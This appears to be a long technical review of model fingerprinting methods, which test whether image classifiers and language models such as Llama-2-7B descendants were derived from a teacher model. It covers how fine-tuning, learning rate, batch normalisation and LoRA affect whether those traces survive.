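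The cheaper models still had their own fingerprints. Tian also asked them to flip a coin or pick a random number, and the pattern of their answers revealed every substitute, even after a handoff. But this test wrongly flagged genuine models as substitutes in long conversations, because its reference answers came from fresh ones. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. The test flagged it as a substitute in every long conversation.

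Tian's remedy was to send the same conversation to the genuine model several times and see whether the suspect reply stood out from the genuine ones. In trials on Sonnet and one OpenAI model, this detected 81% of substitutions after four replies and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. The test identifies which model is answering, not its ancestry, but a text-based test of ancestry should also give descendants and unrelated models the same inputs, including any earlier conversation.

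### Present, not found and absent

A trace counts as present in a student if the student scores higher than unrelated models do under the same conditions, on a test with a known, low rate of false matches. This doesn't show how the trace got there. Two models may share an ancestor without either being the other's teacher, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating their score alone as proof of lineage.

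A score below the threshold establishes only the second verdict, that this test did not find the trace. In the six-test comparison, PCS missed seven of 84 related pairs and ICS missed six of 98, but TrFP recognised every related pair. The 2022 test missed a third of the students built without their teachers' last two blocks, although all of them contained copied layers. Its near-chance results on distilled classifiers also support only this verdict, since a different test might find what that one missed.

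The trace is absent only if no test could do better than chance at telling the student from a comparable model made without the teacher. Experiments can't prove this, because someone may later invent a better test. Researchers can make it more believable by trying several kinds of test, including some that examine the weights and features directly, and by showing that each one detects the trace in students known to carry it. An owner who retrains a student until the 2022 test identifies no teacher has reached the second verdict, but erasure requires the third.

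## Frozen layers, learning rate and batch normalisation

Chen and colleagues also tried their test on students whose copied layers had changed. They measured how often it identified the right teacher when all the copied layers were frozen and when training updated the last one to five blocks of them. Accuracy tended to fall as training updated more blocks. For some teachers, however, it fell only up to three blocks and then recovered as more were updated.

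Chen and colleagues divided ResNet18 and AlexNet into five blocks each, the two VGG networks into six each, DenseNet121 into 11 and MobileNetV2 into 18. Updating five blocks therefore retrains all the blocks a student copied from ResNet18, but less than a third of those it copied from MobileNetV2.

### Two changes at once

A likely explanation for the turning points is that Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 for students with four or five updated blocks, to keep training stable. The number of retrained layers and the size of each update therefore changed together, and there are no comparisons that separate their effects.

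| | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Last three blocks updated | In the experiment | Missing |
| Last four blocks updated | Missing | In the experiment |

Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold matters a great deal with Adam, the optimiser that Chen and colleagues used. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, but Adam first divides the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so the learning rate largely determines how far a weight moves in one step. If Adam updated a weight in the same direction for 1,000 steps, the weight would move about 1 in total at the higher rate and about 0.01 at the lower one.

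The students with one to three updated blocks were all trained at the same learning rate, so the decline over that range is reasonable evidence that retraining more of the late layers weakens the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues suggest that the match recovered at four and five blocks because the lower learning rate changed the weights less. This is plausible, since there is no obvious reason why retraining an extra block at the same rate would restore a match. But the experiment can't show how much of the result comes from the learning rate, or whether four blocks would have been worse than three at a constant rate. Some of the smaller rises and falls may also be due to chance. If each point averages 18 students, as in the experiment with frozen layers, one student changes it by 5.6 percentage points.

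When VGG19 students learned to recognise ten kinds of object, their average accuracy on that task was 88.1% with two updated blocks, 80.8% with three, 67.0% with four and 93.5% with five. Accuracy also recovered suddenly at five blocks for students of several other teachers. If a lower learning rate made training more stable, the recovery should have started at four blocks, where Chen and colleagues say they lowered it. They may have lowered it later than they describe, or four-block training may have had some other problem. Either way, the four-block results are a weak basis for conclusions about the learning rate.

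A learning rate of 0.001 is high for retraining copied layers with Adam, so the students with two or three updated blocks may have lost more of the fingerprint than they would in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Batch normalisation and its running averages

Chen and colleagues measure a teacher's distinctiveness by eccentricity, the gap between the highest matching proportion and the next. Eccentricity fell considerably when they retrained layers copied from ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, but less for the AlexNet and VGG teachers. Chen and colleagues noticed that the first three teachers all use batch normalisation, a step between layers that keeps the features in a steady range.

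During training, batch normalisation takes each feature, subtracts its average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation over that batch. It then multiplies the result by a trained weight and adds a trained constant. A finished classifier may receive only one photo at a time, so it has no batch to average over. It uses running averages that the network collected during training instead:

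output = weight × (feature − running mean) / running standard deviation + constant.

After every training batch, the program updates the running mean:

new running mean = 0.9 × old running mean + 0.1 × batch mean.

It updates the variance, the square of the standard deviation, in the same way. The 0.1 is called the momentum and is the default in PyTorch, the machine-learning library that supplied most of the teachers. After 20 batches, the old mean has 0.9^20, or about 12%, of its original weight. The pet classifier's 2,000 training photos make 63 batches of 32, so after one pass the old mean would count for about 0.1%.

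Batch normalisation updates its running averages without using gradients, so freezing the weights doesn't by itself freeze the averages. Suppose a feature has a running mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the teacher, and a photo gives it a value of 12, which normalises to 1. The student's training images give the same feature an average of 4, with the same standard deviation. After 20 batches, the running mean has fallen to about 4.7 and the photo's normalised value has risen to 3.6, although no weight has changed.

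To prevent this in PyTorch, a developer has to switch the batch normalisation layers to evaluation mode as well as freeze their weights. The TensorFlow tutorial keeps the pet classifier's running averages fixed even while it retrains the later layers, so the student would not drift this way.

A shifted average can break a fingerprinting pair if the shift occurs in an earlier layer, where the photo and the synthetic image still have different features. The search found an image whose features end up the same as the photo's when every layer uses the teacher's averages. With other averages, the later layers may no longer make the features match. A shift only at the last step would move both images' features by the same amount, so they would still match.

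### Why batch normalisation is still only a hypothesis

Chen and colleagues call the running averages a "potential cause" but did not test this by holding them fixed. Comparing their teachers can't confirm it either, because the ones with batch normalisation (ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121) also have shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. The AlexNet and VGG teachers have neither, so the results would look the same if shortcuts made the features drift faster.

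The fully frozen students offer a partial check, since the test traced all 54 of those with one of the three batch-normalised teachers. The paper describes the frozen students' parameters as fixed, which doesn't settle whether their running averages moved during training. If the averages moved, that movement alone didn't defeat the test. If Chen and colleagues held them fixed, the retrained students differed from the frozen ones in both weights and averages, and the comparison can't show which mattered.

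Batch normalisation doesn't erase every fingerprint. *ModelDiff* (2021) took ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 teachers trained on ImageNet and built students from them to recognise 102 kinds of flower or 120 breeds of dog. Training updated the last 10% of the layers, the last 50% or all of them. One test compared the features of teacher and student directly. The paper's own test paired photos with slightly altered copies, measured how far apart each model's outputs were for the two images, and compared these distances between teacher and student. Both tests ranked every true teacher-student pair above all 71 comparison pairs, even when training had updated all the layers.

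Each setting had only four students, and both tests used more information than a single label. The new tasks also probably shifted the running averages relatively little, since flowers and dogs are natural photographs like those in ImageNet. Some of Chen and colleagues' students were trained on handwritten digits, which look very different and would probably shift the averages much further.

### Retraining the last layer or every layer

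Several other studies of image classifiers compare updating only the last layer with updating every layer. The outcome depends heavily on the kind of fingerprint. *IPGuard* (2019) uses 100 images close to the borders between a classifier's labels, where two labels are nearly tied. These borders differ between separately trained classifiers, so the tester counts how often the suspect gives the same labels as the source. The study also made the images with two older methods, FGSM, which alters a photo in a single step, and IGSM, which takes many small steps. The table gives the share of matching labels for a ResNet50 classifier trained on ImageNet.

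| What training changed | IPGuard | IGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| All layers | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| New last layer, others frozen | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| New last layer, all layers updated | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Highest score of an unrelated model | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The same retrained classifier can thus match its source perfectly on one set of images and hardly at all on another. Replacing only the last layer, with the others frozen, also cut the IGSM score from 0.95 to 0.32. Every transfer student has a new last layer, so a label-based score can fall even if the copied features haven't drifted.

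Each of the first four rows describes just one classifier. *IPGuard* also retrained its classifiers on their original training data, which should change the weights little. This may be why its fingerprint did so much better there than in *Copy, Right?* (2021). Both studies used a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos in ten classes. In *IPGuard*, the fingerprint still matched on every image after all the layers were updated, whereas in *Copy, Right?* the match fell too far for the test to identify the retrained copies.

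Retraining seems to have changed the classifier more in *Copy, Right?* than in *IPGuard*. *Copy, Right?* used a small set of images, with rotated and shifted versions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.9%, whereas accuracy in *IPGuard* rose from 91% to 92%. *IPGuard* also placed its fingerprint images at the distance past the border that best separated its own suspect models, while *Copy, Right?* used the same setting for every dataset. Neither study tests these differences separately, so the conflict remains unresolved.

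*Copy, Right?* had better results with its own measures. One is a distance that stays small when images altered to fool the source also fool the suspect. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, it averaged 0.000 when only the last layer was retrained, 0.192 when all layers were retrained, and 0.237 when the last layer was also replaced with a new one. Unrelated classifiers averaged at least 0.92. Retraining every layer therefore moved the students away from the source, but they stayed much closer to it than unrelated models were.

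The study also found that features from shallow layers distinguished copies from unrelated models better than features from deep layers did, because fine-tuning changes the shallow ones less. A tester with access only to labels can't use this, because pairs made from shallow features match on almost any classifier.

Those students all kept their source's task, but *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022) moved a CIFAR-10 classifier to ten new classes. Its test, SAC, compares how two models relate a set of images to one another, as CKA does, but uses the models' outputs instead of their features. When the student returned probabilities, the test had an AUC of 1.0, whether training had updated only the last layer or all of them. When the student returned only labels, the AUC was 0.9 if only the last layer had been updated and 0.0 if all of them had.

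An AUC of 0.0 is odd because an uninformative test should score about 0.5. It means practically every unrelated model scored as more similar to the source than the real students did. *Are You Stealing My Model?* attributes the failure to larger changes in the copied layers, which could explain why the trace disappeared but not why the ranking reversed. Something else must have distinguished the two groups, and a tester who didn't know about it would have judged every copy to be unrelated.

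The last-layer students also classified poorly, so few developers would have used them. They reached 34.0% accuracy on the new task, compared with 77.9% for students with all layers updated and 72.4% for models not copied from the source.

The same study tested EWE, a planted watermark. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of images, the watermark's AUC was 1.00 after training only the last layer and 0.48, no better than guessing, after training all layers. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.00 in both cases, so even for one method, the number of updated layers alone doesn't determine whether the watermark survives.

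### Learning rate, data and the remaining factors

*Copy, Right?* comes closest to a controlled test of the learning rate. It fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier at its usual rate and at rates up to four times as high. The distances based on outputs grew considerably, while those based on internal features stayed fairly stable. A high learning rate can therefore weaken a fingerprint that relies on outputs, with much less effect on one that relies on internal features. It can also harm the student, which lost about 20% of its accuracy at four times the usual rate.

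None of the studies cited here varies the number of training steps alone for students with copied weights. The closest evidence comes from distilled students, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) tested in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for a single pattern of small pixel changes that fools the source on almost any image, then compared how the source and a suspect respond to it. They gave distilled students up to 270 further rounds of training, each with 128 images altered to fool the student. The similarity score began to fall after about 120 rounds and went from 0.99 to 0.89, by which time the students had lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. This kind of training is unusually disruptive, so the gradual decline is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning of copied layers.

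More training data also increased the output-based distances in *Copy, Right?*. This doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because more images also mean more training steps unless the number of passes through the data falls to compensate. When the study moved the classifier to a new task, the distances between internal features were much larger than after fine-tuning on the original task, and they hardly changed as the student received more images from the new task. In that experiment, the task seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

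SAC's label-only results support the same conclusion. After all layers were updated, the AUC was 1.0 for students that kept the original task and 0.0 for those that learned the new one. Both groups had the same number of layers updated, but changing the task also replaces the labels. Some of the drop in AUC may therefore come from comparing labels from different tasks rather than from extra drift in the features.

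Students with fewer classes match by chance more often, even when their features are exact copies of the teacher's, so the number of classes can be mistaken for a factor in survival. None of the studies cited here varies the number of classes after fine-tuning while keeping the images the same.

The only direct comparison of optimisers again comes from distilled students. Peng and colleagues trained students of clothing classifiers with plain gradient descent, Adam and RMSprop, using four network designs. Within any one design, changing the optimiser shifted the average similarity score by at most 0.07. Students averaged at least 0.88 and independently trained models at most 0.11, so the optimiser made little difference to telling them apart. It might matter more when a student starts from the teacher's weights, because it controls how far the student moves from them.

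None of these studies provides controlled evidence on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, a common form of weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.99999 per step. Over 10,000 steps, this would remove about 10% of a weight that the training data did not affect. The effect on a fingerprint could still be small, because batch normalisation with updated averages cancels the change if all the weights in the preceding layer shrink by the same proportion.

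### An experiment that would separate the factors

A factorial experiment trains students with every combination of the chosen settings, so that each factor varies while the others stay the same. For the questions that Chen and colleagues left open, a manageable version could use these:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Copied blocks updated | None, last one, last three, all |
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 |
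| Running averages | Fixed, or allowed to move |
| Student's task | Everyday objects, handwritten digits |
| Teacher | VGG16, VGG16 with batch normalisation, ResNet18 |

PyTorch offers VGG16 both with and without batch normalisation, and neither version has shortcuts, so comparing them would remove the main weakness of the original comparison. ResNet18 would then show whether the findings extend to a network with both batch normalisation and shortcuts. With five students per combination, each starting from a different random final layer, the experiment needs 120 training runs for plain VGG16, which has no running averages to vary, and 240 for each of the other two networks. Saving every student after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show the effect of longer training without extra runs, giving 1,800 saved students from 600 runs.

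The researchers should measure feature drift directly as well as running the label-only test, since either can change without the other. To find out whether fine-tuning changes the rate of false matches, they would also need students trained with the same settings from teachers that are not on the candidate list. They should compare students of similar accuracy, because a very low learning rate may preserve the fingerprint only because the student has barely learned its task. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of AlexNet students with 100 classes fell from 48.9% when four blocks were updated to 34.3% when five were.

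Smaller follow-up experiments could test the other factors. Each CIFAR-100 image is labelled with one of 100 classes and one of 20 broader groups, so researchers could change the number of classes while keeping the images the same. They could also vary the dataset's size while keeping the number of training steps constant, and try different optimisers and amounts of weight decay at one or two of the main settings.

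Students with all blocks frozen but batch normalisation averages still updating would best test the batch normalisation hypothesis. If the test traced them as well as it traced students with fixed averages, changes in the averages alone could not explain why ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121 lost their distinctiveness. If the test failed on them, it would show that a student can lose a recognisable fingerprint while keeping all of its teacher's weights.

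## Why fine-tuning often leaves a fingerprint in place

A fingerprinting pair can survive some change in a student's features because the student only has to give the photo and the synthetic image the same label. The two images' features can move as long as they stay on the same side of every border between labels. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they assumed that a fine-tuned student's features remain close to its teacher's, but they didn't work out how close the features need to be.

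### How much drift a pair can tolerate

A short calculation gives a sufficient condition. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

Suppose the teacher's features for the two images are at most e apart, and fine-tuning moves each image's features by at most d. Suppose also that in the finished student, the photo's features are more than m away from the decision boundary, where the label changes. One route from the student's features for the photo to its features for the synthetic image goes back to the teacher's features for the photo, across to the teacher's features for the synthetic image, and out again to the student's. The three legs are at most d, e and d long. A straight line can't be longer than this route, so the student's features for the two images are at most e + 2d apart. Both images must therefore get the same label whenever

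e + 2d < m.

With e = 0.5 and m = 4, a drift of 1 gives 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is less than m, so the labels agree. A drift of 2 gives 4.5, which is more than m, so the guarantee no longer holds. The labels may still agree, because the calculation assumes that the two images' features move directly away from each other and towards the boundary. If both moved by 2 in the same direction, they would still be 0.5 apart.

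The value of m depends on the student's new final layer as well as on the photo. In the pet classifier, if a score above zero means "dog", the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the final layer's weight vector. A score of 6 and a length of 1.5 give the 4 in the example. Photos that the student labels confidently have a larger m and can tolerate more drift.

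Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, derive a similar condition for a different kind of fingerprint image. They take a photo that the source classifier labels confidently, find the smallest pixel change that flips the label, and push the image further in the same direction. If later modification can shift each class's score by at most ε, the winning class's lead can shrink by up to 2ε, so the image must be far enough past the decision boundary for the new label to lead by more than 2ε. If the image is pushed too far, unrelated classifiers will also give it the new label.

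They estimated both limits from six modified copies of the source and six independently trained classifiers. Under cautious assumptions about the unrelated classifiers, no image satisfied both conditions. Under moderate assumptions, 56 images did, and these images separated copies from unrelated models with an AUC of 0.957 overall and 0.979 for fine-tuned copies. Under the loosest assumptions, 1,158 images qualified, but the overall AUC fell to 0.896. A condition that allows for nearly the worst case can therefore reject fingerprints that work well in practice, and the same is probably true of e + 2d < m.

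### Learning rate, steps and distance travelled

Features drift because weights move. In plain gradient descent, each step moves the weights by the learning rate times the size of the gradient, where both the movement and the gradient are lengths of one long list covering every weight. The weights can't end up further from their starting point than the sum of all the steps, so

distance moved ≤ learning rate × sum of the gradient sizes.

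If the gradients have an average size of 2, then 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 can move the weights by at most 2. The limit is the same for 10,000 steps at 0.0001 because, for a given average gradient size, it depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports such an exchange in small language models trained on English and then fine-tuned on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed. Lower rates also preserved more of the models' English, but the gains shrank as the rate fell, because the weights were by then following nearly the same path in smaller steps. A developer who lowers the rate and keeps training until the student performs equally well may therefore preserve little more of the fingerprint. Lowering the rate without adding steps should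 preserve more, partly because the student learns less.

Early steps can do more damage than later ones. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a model can forget in one step, proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. At the same learning rate, the limit is twice as high at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 1. This supports the usual practice of training a new final layer first, while its errors are large.

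### Why the bound is loose

Steps in different directions partly cancel. If 10,000 steps each have a length of 0.001, they can move the weights at most 10 from the start, but if their directions are random, the distance is typically only about 0.1. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), an early study of image classifiers, reported that the distance from the initial weights grew only logarithmically during training. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds only as much distance as going from 100 to 1,000. Those networks started from random weights, so the study did not measure fine-tuning.

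Random steps also change how learning rate trades off against training time. After T random steps, the typical distance the weights have moved is proportional to the learning rate times √T, so the number of steps needed to move a given distance is proportional to 1/(learning rate)². If the learning rate is ten times lower, moving the same distance takes a hundred times as many steps.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning changed the behavior of small transformers long before it changed their features. They trained the models on sequences generated by an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. In the main experiment, which kept half the rules, the models almost stopped using the others in a time proportional to 1/(learning rate). Their features took orders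 of magnitude more steps to change, on a timescale proportional to 1/(learning rate)². Luo and colleagues attribute this slow drift to noise that accumulates over Adam's updates.

Their measure of the features resembles a fingerprinting pair. They took two inputs that meant the same thing in the original grammar, one of which used a deleted rule, and checked whether the model still gave them nearly the same features. It did, long after its output had changed. A student's behaviour can therefore change considerably while the resemblance within a pair survives. The comparison has two limits. The models had learned in pretraining to treat those inputs alike, whereas a synthetic image matches its photo only because a search adjusted its pixels, and fine-tuning gave the models nothing new to learn.

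Luo and colleagues also found that weight decay made the features change sooner, while a penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the change. They saw a similar gap between output and features in a transformer trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

The distance between old and new weights is a poor guide to how much the features changed unless one knows which weights moved. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image transformer on satellite photos. Training only the last block at a learning rate of 0.0001 changed the weights more than training the whole transformer at 0.00003. Yet the model with only its last block trained kept 83.8% of its original accuracy on an unrelated set of images, while the fully trained model kept only 22.3%.

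Synthetic images weaken the connection further. The search fits each one to the teacher's exact weights, and the match may depend on many large positive and negative contributions that happen to cancel. A small change in the weights could upset that balance while hardly affecting the photo's features. The student is also not trained to preserve its features for coloured noise. A guarantee that covers such images has to allow for the most sensitive ones, which makes it far too pessimistic for the rest. None of the studies of feature drift cited here measured it on fingerprinting pairs.

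### How far features move in practice

Researchers usually measure drift on ordinary inputs by computing CKA between a model's features before and after fine-tuning. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) did this for four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights, updating all the weights at low learning rates, mostly 0.00002, for one to three passes through the data. The features changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA was still between 0.7 and 0.9.

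Features can move much further. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image transformer on ImageNet, and CKA fell to 0.40. They also used a separate network to break the features down into recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". Only 19% of the original model's concepts remained after fine-tuning.

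| Study | Fine-tuning | Where measured | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Language models, all weights | Last tenth of the layers | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Xia | CLIP on satellite photos, all weights | Average of 12 blocks | 0.802 |
| Xia | CLIP on satellite photos, LoRA | Average of 12 blocks | 0.900 |
| Xia | CLIP on pet breeds, all weights | Average of 12 blocks | 0.676 |
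| Xia | CLIP on pet breeds, LoRA | Average of 12 blocks | 0.935 |
| Morelli and colleagues | CLIP on ImageNet, all weights | Final features | 0.40 |
| Morelli and colleagues | The same, with a penalty on feature change | Final features | 1.00 |

The ImageNet experiment may have produced a lower score partly because Morelli and colleagues used the full ImageNet training set and measured only the final features, while Xia used about 1,500 images per task and averaged over early and late blocks. The two experiments also used different inputs.

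The drift in the ImageNet experiment wasn't necessary for accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3%. When Morelli and colleagues added a penalty for moving the features, accuracy reached 82.8%, while CKA stayed at 1.00 to two decimal places. They wanted the model to handle unfamiliar images better. Earlier researchers had the same goal, including Kumar and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features. A developer who adds such a penalty for this purpose would probably also preserve the teacher's fingerprint.

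CKA doesn't measure d directly. For example, it ignores a rotation of all the features together, even though that could move each image's features a long way. Such a rotation doesn't change the distance between any two images' features, so a high CKA is still an encouraging sign that a fingerprint survives. But CKA describes the overall pattern across many inputs, so a single pair can separate without changing it much.

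Fine-tuning usually changes the late layers most. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of a robot-control model and found that they differed in the last third of the main network, with the early and middle layers intact. The 2022 test relies on late features.

How far fine-tuning moves a network also depends on the starting model. *TLDChoiceNet* (2026) found that weights moved less during fine-tuning when the pretraining data resembled the new data. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned language models from different stages of pretraining at the same learning rate. Features drifted further in the "sharper" models, whose loss rises more steeply when their weights move. Two teachers could therefore lose their fingerprints at different speeds under identical fine-tuning. This might explain some of the differences between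 teachers when Chen and colleagues retrained their last few blocks.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many developers who adapt large models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is a layer's original weight matrix and x is its input, the new output is

Wx + BAx.

In a layer that is 4,096 numbers wide, a rank-8 correction uses a matrix A that turns the 4,096 inputs into eight numbers, and a matrix B that turns those eight back into 4,096. Training sets the 65,536 weights in A and B and does not change the 16.8 million in W, the layer's original weight matrix.

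The correction is zero for any input that makes all eight numbers zero. Eight equations can remove at most eight dimensions, so the layer acts exactly as before on at least 4,088 of the 4,096 input dimensions. For example, if inputs had three numbers and A computed only the first minus the second, the input 5, 5, 7 would give zero and receive no correction, while 5, 3, 7 would give 2 and receive one.

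Even with 99.8% of input dimensions unaffected, more than 0.2% of the fingerprint can change. Real inputs rarely lie entirely within the unaffected dimensions, and training adjusts A so that inputs that matter for the new task fall partly outside them. The next layer then receives a changed input, so its output would shift even if it had no correction of its own. Over dozens of layers, small corrections can alter features in many more than eight dimensions.

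A low-rank update can also be large. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) examined the directions in which each weight matrix stretches its inputs most. It found that LoRA had added strong new directions, which it called intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning had not. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) derived the update strength at which these dimensions should appear, and the prediction was within a factor of two for 82.2% of layers. Forgetting began to rise sharply at about the typical layer's predicted threshold. A weak LoRA update may therefore leave a fingerprint almost untouched even when a strong one of the same rank does not.

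Xia's results suggest that LoRA usually preserves more of the original features. At the best learning rate for each method, shown in the table, LoRA had the higher CKA score on both tasks, even though its rate was three to ten times as high. Its accuracy was two percentage points lower on the satellite photos and slightly higher on the pet breeds. Drift also depends on the task. *SliceFine* (2025) measured it for updates of rank 1 to 7 on several language tasks. The features hardly moved at any rank when a model learned to recognise paraphrases, but for sentiment and grammar the upper layers drifted more as the rank increased.

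### A theorem about filter frequencies

The arguments so far show only that fine-tuning changes a network by a limited amount. In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something in the filters of convolutional layers that gradient descent doesn't change at all. These filters are small grids of weights that slide across an image or a map of features.

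The theorem concerns frequency components. Any grid of numbers is a sum of waves, ranging from a constant (zero frequency) through slow waves to rapid ones that alternate from cell to cell. The frequency components are the amounts of each wave. Tang, Chen and colleagues adapted the standard method of calculating them so that it also works on a filter's weights.

In its exact form, the theorem applies to a layer whose input contains only the zero frequency, which means every cell has the same value. Gradient descent then never changes certain frequency components of the layer's filters. Suppose a filter has one row of three weights, 2, 5 and 1, and every input cell is 4. Each weight multiplies a 4 at every position, so all three have the same gradient and move by the same amount, perhaps to 1.7, 4.7 and 0.7. The differences between them stay the same. The protected components correspond to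 waves that complete whole cycles across the filter. Adding the same amount to every weight doesn't change these components, because the ups and downs of each wave cancel.

| What the exact theorem requires | How far ordinary networks meet it |
|---|---|
| The filter moves one cell at a time and wraps around at the edges | Many layers do move one cell at a time, but most add zeros at the edges instead of wrapping |
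| Each channel of the input has the same value in every cell | Photos and feature maps contain edges and textures, so they almost never meet this |
| Training uses plain gradient descent | Developers often use Adam, but it also moves weights equally if their gradients have always been equal |

Because real inputs aren't constant, Tang, Chen and colleagues add an approximate version. If the input contains only low frequencies, up to two waves across the map, the components nearest to the protected ones stay "relative stable". This version doesn't quantify the remaining change or give an upper limit on how much small changes might add up over thousands of steps.

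The approximation also gets worse on small maps. The theorem's formula includes a coefficient for how strongly each wave in the input affects each component of the filter. For a filter three cells wide, the slowest wave affects a protected component at about 13% of the maximum strength on a map 30 cells wide, and at about 45% on a map nine cells wide. Many networks shrink their maps as they go deeper, so the protection the theorem describes is weaker in late layers.

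Ordinary feature maps don't meet even the low-frequency condition, so *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, a preprint, adds a module beside an existing layer to meet it. The module removes everything except the lowest frequencies from its input, then applies 256 filters that carry the owner's mark. This makes the condition true by design, but only for the added filters. The mark, which the preprint calls a watermark, is a planted fingerprint, and the theorem doesn't explain why natural fingerprints survive in the rest of a network.

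Tang, Chen and colleagues tested the module by training AlexNet and ResNet18 with it on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuning each network on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech-101, a collection of object photos. They counted a frequency component as preserved if its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.995. All the marked components were preserved in all four fine-tuned networks, which were also slightly more accurate than networks without the module. Multiplying the module's weights by 10 or 100, or reordering its filters, did not remove the mark either.

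These are strong results for a first test, but the published abstract's phrase "theoretically guaranteed robustness" is too strong. The module lets through slow waves as well as the constant part, so only the approximate version applies to it. The evidence that the remaining changes stay small comes from four fine-tuned networks. The preprint also gives no detection rates for unrelated networks, although a similarity of 0.995 would rarely arise by chance. Reading the mark requires the student's weights, so a tester who sees only labels couldn't use it.

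## Language models after billions of tokens of further training

Meta trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens and released it in 2023. Other developers have since copied its weights and trained them further, on 5 million to 700 billion tokens. Their models show how well natural fingerprints survive much heavier retraining than the image classifiers received.

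### What the tests compare

A language model of this kind passes each token's features through a few dozen layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The layer adds its results to the features it received and passes on the total.

PCS compares the weights directly. It puts all of a model's weights in one long list and calculates the cosine similarity between two models' lists, a and b:

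PCS = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

Identical lists score 1, and those of unrelated models usually score close to 0. The comparison works only if each weight lines up with its counterpart, and it may not, because the order of a model's neurons is arbitrary. Suppose a feed-forward layer has two neurons, with incoming weights 2 and 5 and outgoing weights 3 and 1. Swapping the neurons changes the list from 2, 5, 3, 1 to 5, 2, 1, 3. The model still computes the same function, but its PCS with the original is 26/39, or about 0.67.

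ICS avoids this problem by multiplying weights together before comparing them. In the example, 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 is 11 whichever neuron comes first. In a real model, ICS multiplies weight matrices from the last two layers with the embeddings of 4,096 rare tokens. An embedding is the list of features that a token starts with. PCS and ICS both come from HuRef, a method that Xu and colleagues describe in their survey. HuRef also turns these matrix products into a picture so people can compare models by eye.

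REEF compares features at a single layer using CKA, so it doesn't need to match individual weights. In the 22-model comparison by Zeng and colleagues, it ranked the true parent among its top three candidates for 21 models.

TrFP, from Tang, Wu and colleagues, measures how the features move from layer to layer. For each of 200 prompts, it records three numbers at every layer:

- the size of the layer's change relative to the features it received
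- the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's
- the total distance from the starting features.

If a layer receives features of length 10 and adds a change of length 2, the ratio is 0.2. If the next layer's ratio is 0.3, the difference between them is 0.1. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so the order of the features doesn't affect them. TrFP subtracts each layer's average over the prompts, leaving the model's particular reaction to each prompt, and then compares two models' results using cosines.

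### Six descendants of Llama-2-7B

Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six models that developers had built from it.

| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | PCS | ICS | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9980 | 0.9943 | 0.9978 | 0.9996 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B (chat) | 370 million | 0.9986 | 0.9941 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9996 | 0.9993 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |
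| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9276 | 0.4626 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.5333 | 0.0175 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma-7B (mathematics) | 700 billion | 0.5081 | 0.0159 | 0.9979 | 0.9995 |

Scores from CREF and AttnDiff, the other two tests based on internal features, also stayed above 0.98 for all six. But TrFP was the only feature-based test that gave unrelated models much lower scores, averaging 0.25.

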